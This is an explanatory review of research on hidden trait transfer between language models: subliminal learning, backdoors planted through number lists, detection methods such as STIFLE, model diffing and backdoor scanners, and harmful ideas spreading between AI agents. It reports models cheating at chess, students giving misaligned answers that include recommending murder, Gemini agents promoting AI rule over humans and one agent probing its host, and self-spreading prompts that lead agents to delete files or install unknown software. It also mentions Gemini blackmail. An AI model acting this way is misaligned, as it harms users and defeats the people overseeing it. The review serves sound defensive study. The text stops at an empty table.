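In this experiment, negative emotion passed from the teacher, Gemma 3 27B, to the student, a pretrained Qwen model. Google had not found such a transfer. Even after a filter removed 1,011 answers with any trace of negative emotion, the student scored 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion, clearly higher than a student taught by Meta's Llama. A stricter filter that removed almost twice as many answers lowered the score only to 0.63. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models did not lower the score, so the student was probably not imitating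 Gemma's reputation.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Gemma 3 27B expresses strong negative emotion unusually often, so it may have had more to pass on. In an earlier benchmark, more than 70% of its long conversations contained such emotion, compared with less than 1% for models from other companies. The inherited trait was much milder than the original, and most of the student's emotional answers scored only 1 to 4.

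The researcher added a third trait, denying documented facts about subjects that China's government censors. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of such facts in the test. Only 4 of its 20,000 training answers mentioned these subjects, and the researcher deleted them. The student, a small Llama model, still denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1% before training.

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones. The researcher wrote 660 prompts about China and had a more honest model answer them. With these answers in the training data, the student's rate fell to about 5%. When the answers came from Qwen instead, the rate rose to 48%.

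Date doubt is the least confirmed of the three traits Google reported. The replication could not study it because a short version of the test found no doubt in any model, including Gemini 3 Flash, which Google says has the trait. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post tried a few open models and found that Google's doubted the date only slightly more than Qwen did. The reader also asked the team to publish its 800 prompts, which would let others check whether the test explains the difference in results.

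Replacing answers is a promising repair, but a developer has to know which trait to look for, guess which prompts affect it, and have another model that answers those prompts well. That model may pass on its own traits. Google has not yet tried the repair on Gemini's full SFT data. Its experiments used 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, so a few hundred replacements might not be enough in a much larger set written mostly for Gemini.

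## Traits passed on through unrelated text

A language model told to love owls can pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up its teacher's trait from training data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. The effect occurs mainly between models that share a base model, so it probably doesn't explain Gemini's inherited traits.

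### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. Give the model a system prompt telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This makes it the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher 30,000 times to continue a short list of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list, which removed 23–38% of them, and pick 10,000 of the rest at random.
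4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those lists, without the owl prompt, going through them ten times. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The original model answered "owl" 12% of the time, and the student more than 60% of the time. Cloud and colleagues repeated this with four other animals and five trees, and every student named its teacher's favourite more often than the original model did. They had picked all ten animals and trees, including the owl, partly based on preliminary experiments, but a second set of 15 animals, chosen in advance, gave similar results.

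Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt showed no comparable shift, so number lists alone don't make a model prefer owls. Numbers from a teacher that preferred a different animal didn't increase the student's preference for owls either, and often reduced it. The student's score on a general knowledge test fell by only about four percentage points, so it still worked normally.

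The effect was weaker when the team asked for stories or gave multiple-choice questions. It was also less reliable in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, where preferences for some animals transferred strongly and others not at all.

### Harmful answers from harmless numbers

To test a more serious trait, the team used emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers about other subjects. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 911.

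The students then answered eight neutral questions, including what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged nearly 10% of the answers to be misaligned. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0%, and students of two control teachers stayed below 1%. One control teacher had learned to write secure code, and the other had learned from the same insecure code but with prompts that requested it for educational purposes.

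The 10% figure is probably too high for ordinary conversation, because the team added an instruction to answer in a short list of words. This made the questions look more like the training data, and the team reports that it increased the effect.

A second version of the experiment was closer to how developers work. The misaligned teacher solved school maths problems and wrote out its reasoning. The team trained the student only on solutions that had the right answer and that GPT-4.1 judged free of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and a few of these recommended murder. The rate for the controls was less than 1%. Developers often train models on correct solutions from earlier versions, and checking the final answer would not stop a trait that spreads this way.

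### Why the base model matters

Training Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass on traits, nor did training GPT-4.1 nano on lists from Qwen2.5-7B. Among the OpenAI models tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer had said in an interview that these two models share a starting point, which GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not share.

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs with no meaning and trained the teacher only on the ordinary ones. They then trained a student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student became good at recognising digits without training on any, provided it started with the same weights as the teacher.

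A student that started with different weights from the teacher learned nothing about digits, but some of the effect returned if the student first learned to imitate the untrained teacher's extra outputs. A company that distils a model from another family might make its own model susceptible to that family's traits in this way, although nobody has shown this with large language models.

### What the theorem proves

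The team also proved that some transfer is almost unavoidable under idealised conditions. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small step d. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output then changes by about Jd, where J records how strongly each weight affects that output. The student takes one training step to imitate the new output. If the training measures squared error, the student's step is approximately

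s = k × Jᵀ(Jd)

where k is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's step shows whether the two point the same way:

d · s = k × |Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher or at a right angle to the teacher's path, but never away. If the teacher took its step to get better at some task, the student also gets slightly better at it, unless it moved at a right angle.

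A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The teacher's training raises the first weight by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.1, and the student imitates it on the unrelated input (1, 1), with k = 0.5:

change in the teacher's output: 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1

student's step: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for each weight

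d · s = (0.2 × 0.05) + (−0.1 × 0.05) = 0.005

The student's second weight moved the wrong way, but the student as a whole is closer to the teacher than before.

The proof requires the teacher and student to start with identical weights. If their starting weights differ, the student mostly learns the general differences between the two models, and the small change that gave the teacher its trait hardly affects the student's first training step.

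The theorem covers one very small step in which the student imitates the teacher's complete output. It doesn't show that the effect will be large enough to notice, or that it will last through thousands of steps on sampled and filtered text. It also doesn't cover data from several sources, some of which might push the student the other way. Strictly, it doesn't even apply to the main owl experiment, because that teacher had a different prompt and not different weights. (Teachers made by fine-tuning gave similar results.)

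The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but in experiments reported in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), language models trained that way did not pick up the trait. They did when trained with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Another group has reported that the trait can be passed on with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. The theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but experiments are needed to establish when it happens in practice.

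### Abilities, backdoors and cheating

A preference for owls is simple enough to produce with a one-line prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, published in October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits can spread the same way. They used recent open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with the same base model for teacher and student.

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
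|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | About 90,000 number lists, with token probabilities | 0.0% (prompts without a female name) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating at chess | 100,000 number lists, with token probabilities | 10.9% of games (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly all games |
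| An arbitrary mathematical function | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers, with token probabilities | R² = 0.27 (best straight-line formula) | R² = 0.38 | R² = 0.92 |

The letter-counting result is the closest to ordinary distillation, because the student trained on plain text, from which the team had removed anything about letters or spelling. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so the improvement came from the teacher. But the original model could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened an existing ability.

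The mathematical function tests whether a student can learn something entirely new. It turns four whole numbers into four others using a small neural network with random settings, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and the team removed all digits and task-related words from its output. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct results, compared with 27% for the best straight-line formula, so the student had learned part of the function's more complicated shape. Two other random functions gave similar but weaker results.

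This transfer required the teacher's token probabilities. At each position, the student learned from the probabilities of up to 32 of the teacher's most likely next tokens, instead of only the token the teacher wrote. When the team trained a student on the text alone, R² was 0.00. That student still learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases, but the numbers were no better than guesses. A developer distilling its own model has the token probabilities, but someone who collects a chatbot's answers from the web usually has only the text.

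The backdoor is worrying because neither its trigger nor its effect appeared in the training data, which contained only numbers. The students also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never trained on. But the rate for names it had trained on varied from 15.0% to 38.8% between students, and the researchers had aided the transfer by keeping only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. In a separate test without token probabilities, a student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers later reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

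In the chess experiment, the model played against a strong program and could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students of the cheating teacher won 43.2% of their games. Control students, including some taught by models with random changes to their internal activity, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, less than the original model. Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

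Dubiński and colleagues regard these results as proof that such transfer is possible but make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training. Every student did worse than its teacher, and some training choices that strengthened the effect are unusual in practice.

### Could the filters have missed something?

According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the original study's filters left meaningful references to the teachers' traits in the data. If so, the students learned from ordinary clues that the researchers missed, and a better filter might solve the problem.

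Alex Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers "can't tell the difference" between lists linked to different traits any better than chance. The paper also argues that the lists had little room to hint at an owl, because they used only 16 different characters, none of them letters. Putting the whole dataset into a model's prompt, instead of training on it, did not make the model favour the animal. The paper adds that a real clue about owls should have worked on other companies' models too, but the lists did not.

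These arguments are convincing for the number lists but weaker for the maths solutions, which contain ordinary English. The filters removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the control teachers, so the misaligned teacher's unfiltered work was noticeably different. The filter model was also poor at telling the misaligned teacher's solutions from an aligned teacher's. That could mean either that the solutions contained few signs of misalignment or that the model missed them. Training a student from another model family on the same solutions would help to settle this, but the team ran its cross-family test only with number lists.

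The arbitrary function is better evidence against Hickok's explanation than the owl is. A careless filter could miss associations with owls, such as forests or night-time, but a random formula has no such associations, so it is hard to see what the filter could have left in a list of words that would teach the student the formula.

Filters can also fail on text with a readable meaning. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

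### How numbers could carry a preference

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, based on linked tokens, a few decisive tokens and a shared direction in the model's activity.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues argue in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that a model can't represent every token independently, because it has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand internal dimensions. Raising the probability of one token therefore also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, "owl" is linked to "087" and "cat" to "23". A teacher model that prefers owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student model that learned this habit would also become more likely to say "owl". Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90% without any training.

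Linked tokens are probably only part of the answer. When Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%, which should exclude most linked numbers, transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. A commenter on *It's Owl in the Numbers* noted that shuffling the numbers greatly reduced the effect in the original study. If particular numbers carried the preference, their order should hardly matter. Blank and colleagues add that a student that has learned to prefer cats never names them as its least favourite animal, although a general boost to the word "cat" should make that answer more likely too. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that linked tokens contribute to the transfer of a preference through number lists but are not the main cause.

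The second explanation attributes the effect to the few positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). They also found that transfer continues when the data contains no linked tokens. In Tang and Yen's experiments with correct science answers, however, much of the effect remained after they skipped the tokens on which teachers would differ. This explanation identifies where the signal is, but not how training on a choice between two numbers makes a model love owls.

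Blank and colleagues offer an answer to that. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and adding a fixed list to it, called a steering vector, can push the model towards a topic or mood. The team measured the push that a prompt such as "You love cats" gives the teacher, and the push that training gives the student:

teacher's vector = average activity with the cat prompt − average activity with a neutral prompt

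student's vector = average activity after training − average activity before training

As training went on, the two vectors pointed more and more in the same direction. The team then tested whether this direction causes the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, its student gained almost no preference. When they added it to a model without the cat prompt, that model's numbers passed on the preference. When they removed the student's vector from a trained student, its preference fell by more than half.

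The cat vector also changes which numbers the model chooses, in ways that depend on how that model arranges its concepts. The student can reproduce those choices by learning the same vector, and it gets the love of cats as a side effect. This would explain why the base model matters, since another model's vector for cats would affect its numbers differently. It also explains why preferences for only some animals transfer. Among 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, four had vectors that never made the untrained model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

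*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared these ideas by how well each predicted changes in students' preferences. Across 12 sets of traits and training methods, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 for a measure based on steering vectors, but only from −0.13 to 0.44 for two measures based on linked tokens. The paper also found that in 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that loved emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tested a student only for its teacher's trait could therefore miss the largest change.

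Steering vectors are the best explanation so far for how simple preferences are passed on, but they don't fully explain how abilities are. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and the model steered with it reached 48.8% accuracy, below the best student's 59.8%. On texts with more of the letter than any training example, the steered model was never right, while the student was right 11.1% of the time. But they tried only vectors added at a single layer, so a more complex version of the explanation could still be right.

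### What weakens the effect

Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). One reason may be that each example has very little effect. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored number lists by how much more likely they were to come from a teacher with the trait. A list's score barely predicted the effect of training on that list alone, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. The correlation rose to 0.77 to 0.85 when the team sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. Averaging over a group removes noise, which alone raises the correlation, but the result fits the idea that many small effects in the same direction add up. That would also explain why inspecting individual examples reveals nothing.

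The effect also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using different system prompts for training and testing. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a wolf when the model was asked for its favourite animal:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
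|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT-style prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The preference was strong only when a model had the same named identity in training and testing. With Qwen's prompt, much of the effect depended on the word "Qwen". When the team switched off the trained changes only at that word, the preference largely disappeared. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. But this instability could also make a trait harder to notice, because the training prompt acts much like a backdoor trigger.

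The effect also depends on the training method. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three open models. If this holds generally, developers who train all the weights face much less risk. The OpenAI results don't settle the question, because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. With LoRA, at least, the effect extends beyond number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences spread through all eight of the new training tasks it tested.

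The simplest protection is to choose a teacher from another model family. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% on letter counting after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between families. But many developers train new models on the output of their own earlier ones, which may share a base model. A teacher from another family can also pass on traits by other routes, as happened with Gemini.

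For a teacher with the same base model, Liu and colleagues propose a penalty during training that applies whenever the student moves too far along the direction of a known trait. In one test this cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The developer has to know which trait to guard against in order to measure its direction. (The next section covers ways to find an unknown trait, including from the changes in a model's weights.)

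## Finding an inherited trait without knowing what it is

A developer who suspects that a student model has learned to love owls can ask it about owls, but doesn't know what to ask when the trait is unknown. In October 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposed a method called STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), which looks for such a trait in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. Other researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, or scan it for backdoors. These methods have found many planted traits in experiments, but none can rule out a hidden trait.

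### What stays the same from task to task

In STIFLE, one teacher model writes several datasets, such as number lists, maths solutions and news summaries. The developer trains a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. The datasets call for different skills, so the changes due to skills vary between copies. But a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way in every copy.

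Averaging the changes cancels out much of what is peculiar to one dataset. The average may still point mostly towards skills, though, because developers usually distil a model to pass on skills, and any trait is a small part of the change. STIFLE corrects for this by giving less weight to directions in which the copies disagree:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

Here Δ̄ is the mean weight change, and S is the spread matrix, which measures how much the changes vary in each direction and whether they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, shrinks the mean along directions where the changes vary a lot, and dividing by the denominator scales the result to length 1.

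Suppose that a model has only two directions, one for skill and one for the trait, and that three datasets change it by (10, 1.1), (2, 1.1) and (6, 0.8):

mean change: (6, 1)

variance of the skill changes: (4² + 4² + 0²) / 3 ≈ 10.67

variance of the trait changes: (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.02

mean divided by variance: (6 / 10.67, 1 / 0.02) ≈ (0.56, 50)

The mean points mostly at skill, but the final result points almost wholly at the trait. (Plain division works here because the skill and trait changes in these numbers are uncorrelated.)

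The paper also proves a limit on the error. It defines the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by the square of its mean, which is 0.02 for this trait and 10.67 / 36 ≈ 0.296 for the skill. If the method's assumptions hold, the share of the result's squared length that points away from the trait is at most about

(0.02 / 0.296)² ≈ 0.005

In the experiments, each copy had about 20 million trainable numbers, so S would have 400 trillion entries. Because S was built from only nine weight changes, the researchers could get the answer from a nine-by-nine table instead. But with only nine datasets, the proof allows for at most seven independent skills shared between tasks, and a large distillation project probably passes on many more.

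### Removing the direction, or amplifying it

Once the developer has the direction û, the next step is to edit a trained model along it:

new weights = base weights + Δ − α × (the part of Δ along û)

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 removes that part completely. The further α rises above 1, the more it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

The researchers used a system prompt to give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for one of nine animals. For each animal, this teacher model produced data for ten tasks: six kinds of list, code, maths problems, common-sense questions and news summaries. The researchers filtered out references to the animal, including names such as Lionel and Leo in the lion-loving teacher's lists, and used each task's data to train a small LoRA add-on. To edit the model trained on one task, they calculated the direction from the models trained on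 the other nine tasks, so the direction had to work on a model that wasn't used to calculate it.

On every task, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the preference with almost no measured loss of task performance. But the performance tests were narrow. The test for lists checked only whether the model followed the format rules, and code had no performance test. The tests would reveal obvious damage on the tasks they covered, but not the loss of an unrelated ability.

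To find out what an unknown direction means, a developer can raise α well above 1 and read the model's answers. The preference returned when α was between about 1 and 5, while task performance dropped sharply. Between 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when asked for its least favourite animal or the capital of France, which a developer would easily notice. Above 8, it produced nonsense. It is not obvious why pushing the model away from a preference makes it mention the animal more.

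This test is easier than a real investigation because the researchers counted mentions of an animal they had planted, rather than asking someone who didn't know the animal to identify it. A tendency to accept risks to people would be harder to recognise than a preference for owls, since no single word would keep appearing in the amplified answers.

### When the trait transfers unevenly

The method assumes that the trait changes every copy by a similar amount. Suppose instead that nearly all of it comes through the third dataset, so that the trait changes in the earlier example are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8. Their mean is still 1, but their variance rises to 1.62:

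mean divided by variance: (6 / 10.67, 1 / 1.62) ≈ (0.56, 0.62)

The result now reflects skill almost as much as the trait, so removing it would damage the skill too. Transfer was uneven in the researchers' experiments. A preference for giraffes passed strongly through lists of names but not at all through news summaries.

The researchers argue that this kind of failure is mostly harmless, because a trait that transfers erratically is unlikely to appear reliably in the student. That is reasonable for a general preference but not for a backdoor, which is dangerous even if it appears in only one situation. They used the same system prompt for all ten tasks and left traits that appear only under certain conditions to future work.

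STIFLE also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait. This assumption would be false if Gemini's blackmail came from a general tendency to role-play, as Engels and Nanda propose. Datasets with more role-play would then pass on more of both the skill and the trait, and the method could not separate them cleanly.

The calculation returns a direction even if the teacher has no unwanted trait. In these experiments, the teacher was the base model with an added prompt, so there was little to find besides the prompt's effect. A real teacher has many consistent habits, such as a usual sign-off or a way of formatting answers, and the direction would probably mix several of them. STIFLE is therefore a screening tool, and a person has to work out what the direction does before deciding whether to remove it. If amplifying the direction changes nothing, that rules out only traits that meet the method's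 assumptions.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually doesn't have the several datasets that STIFLE needs. If the original model is also available, they can compare the two directly, which researchers call model diffing.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions. They used a tool to translate this average difference into the words it made more likely. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered questions, to exaggerate what fine-tuning had changed.

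The researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the model had learned. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 test models, with five questions to each model. An agent without the activity differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. One test model was a student that had learned to love cats from number lists. "Cat" was near the top of the word list for that model, and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions.

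These results probably overstate how well the method would work on commercial models. Each test model had trained on examples with a single theme, and the team found that the traces came from overfitting to that theme. Mixing in unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

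Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the two models' outputs. At each position in a set of web texts, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most after fine-tuning, then found the tokens that appeared on the most lists. This worked better than activity differences in every mixture of fine-tuning text and unrelated text they tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text.

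They also tried it on a more realistic case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, were based on false beliefs about what AI graders reward. The most frequent tokens, which included "chocolate", were related to at least a third of the biases. But the team already had the full list of biases when it matched tokens to them. An investigator who saw "chocolate" without that list would still have to discover what the model does with it.

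An even simpler approach is to have another language model read both models' answers and describe the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, the tools that Goodfire used on Olmo 3. This approach can be used on closed models, but it can only find differences that show up in the answers being compared.

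### Searching a model for backdoors

To find a backdoor by ordinary testing, a tester would have to guess its trigger. A scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) searches for the trigger without needing a clean copy of the model. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model tends to repeat pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
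- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable.
- Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to produce text it has memorised, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that gives a fixed response, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms.

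The first sign of an inherited trait can be very faint. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a specific prompt concerned the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made this text stand out, but the text would not have activated the backdoor.

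In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested whether a defender could recover the triggers. The defender knew which behaviour to look for but had no clean model for comparison. The most successful method was to try about 24,000 tokens one by one and measure how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases.

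However, the team had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender could find a single-token trigger by testing every token in the vocabulary, but with 24,000 tokens, a two-token trigger could be any of 576 million pairs. The method also can't find a trigger that isn't a specific string, such as any discussion of a certain person. And in one model, 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so a high score for the real trigger didn't distinguish it from the others.

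In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared several model-diffing methods on the same backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They used six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and six more that they had trained to be harder to detect. The best method compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and estimated which words the changes would make more likely in the output. For 11 of the 12 models, its top ten words included one that described the backdoor's behaviour. Each method failed against at least one way of hiding a backdoor.

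The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words about refusal ranked just as high in the control, so their rank showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that the model had a backdoor. The poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than a real attack would likely use, and the team has not tested smaller shares.

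### What a clean result can establish

The methods need different levels of access, and each has its own blind spots:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| STIFLE | The base model, several datasets from one teacher and a training run for each | Traits that transfer unevenly or come with a skill |
| Activity differences | The weights of the original and fine-tuned models | Traits learned from broad or diluted data |
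| Output differences | Both models' scores for every possible next token | Behaviour that leaves no trace on ordinary text |
| Weight differences | The weights of both models | Backdoors that are a small part of the fine-tuning |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights of the suspect model only | Backdoors with varied responses |
| Trying possible triggers | The ability to query the model, and a behaviour to look for | Long phrases, and triggers based on a topic |

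Someone who can only chat with a closed model can't use most of these methods, though the company that trained it could use all of them.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on which backdoors are likely. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models have a backdoor that gives a fixed response, and that a scanner misses 5 in 41 of these and never raises a false alarm:

backdoored models missed: 10 × 5/41 ≈ 1.2

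models that pass: 990 + 1.2 = 991.2

chance that a model that passes has a backdoor: 1.2 / 991.2 ≈ 0.12%

If 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a clean scan reduces the chance that a given model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. But if the scanner can't detect any of the ten, all 1,000 models pass and the chance stays at 1%. The tester can't know which case applies, because the scanner's miss rate was measured on backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

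The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still get through 13 clean models in a row without a false alarm about one time in 18.

A positive result is easier to check than a negative one. If a scanner flags a possible trigger, the tester can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

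## Messages that spread between AI agents

A harmful idea can also spread between AI agents without changing their weights. One agent reads a message from another, saves part of it in a file, and later repeats it to a third. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would not detect this, because the idea is in the messages and files.

An early example was Morris II (2024), in which self-copying prompts spread among simulated email assistants. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and passed from agent to agent up to five times in a row. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped it completely.

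*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines ideas that spread because agents accept them and decide to pass them on. The team had a language model rewrite the test messages over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. The results therefore show what a determined attacker might achieve, not how often ideas spread by accident.

### Two simulated settings

In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. They could edit shared files, send one another private messages and keep notes in a memory file. The researchers instructed one agent to spread an idea and let it only send messages. The ideas ranged from fairly harmless ones, such as concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems, to harmful ones, such as the dominance of one country or of AI over humans.

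Before the session ended, the other agents learned they were about to lose their conversation and had one last chance to write what mattered to them in their memory files. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3. The team counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly argued for the idea. In the whale test, a file that retold the story without adding any arguments scored only 1.

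In the second setting, agents met in pairs, each on its own computer. After ten turns each, they lost their conversation but kept their files, and the infected agents then met new ones. Here an agent generally counted as infected if its files contained the idea and instructions likely to make it spread the idea in the next session. This setting is a better test of whether an idea can spread far, because the first agent can't keep repeating it to everyone.

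### Which models passed the ideas on

In the coding team, agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea that AI should rule over humans, while agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The AI welfare idea spread among agents running every model except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents didn't write it to memory, apparently because they weren't capable enough. Both kinds of idea spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest.

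Some of the infected Gemini agents stopped coding, wrote files promoting rule by AI and discussed how to shut out teammates who had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the cloud service that hosted the experiment.

For the chain, the team also developed four messages that asked agents to do something specific. One advertised a cryptocurrency, one secretly altered a programming tool, one deleted a user's files and one installed software from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku and Gemini Flash agents, so a model that rejects a harmful ideology may still accept a harmful task if the message presents it as useful:

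| Model | AI rule over humans (coding team) | Requests for an action (chain) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as in Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also strongly resisted the action messages, though less so when it had no instructions about its role. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed their messages on Haiku and Gemini Flash, which may make other models look safer than they are. But they also tried to develop messages for Sonnet 4.6 specifically, and even the harmless ones failed.

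Newer models are not all resistant. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), published in September, tested personal assistants that belonged to different people and never sent one another messages. Their only contact was through documents that their users shared. Each run began with one infected document in a simulated workplace or household with 3 to 12 assistants:

| Model | Assistants that saved the attacker's goal | Runs in which a chain reached a fourth assistant |
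|---|---|---|
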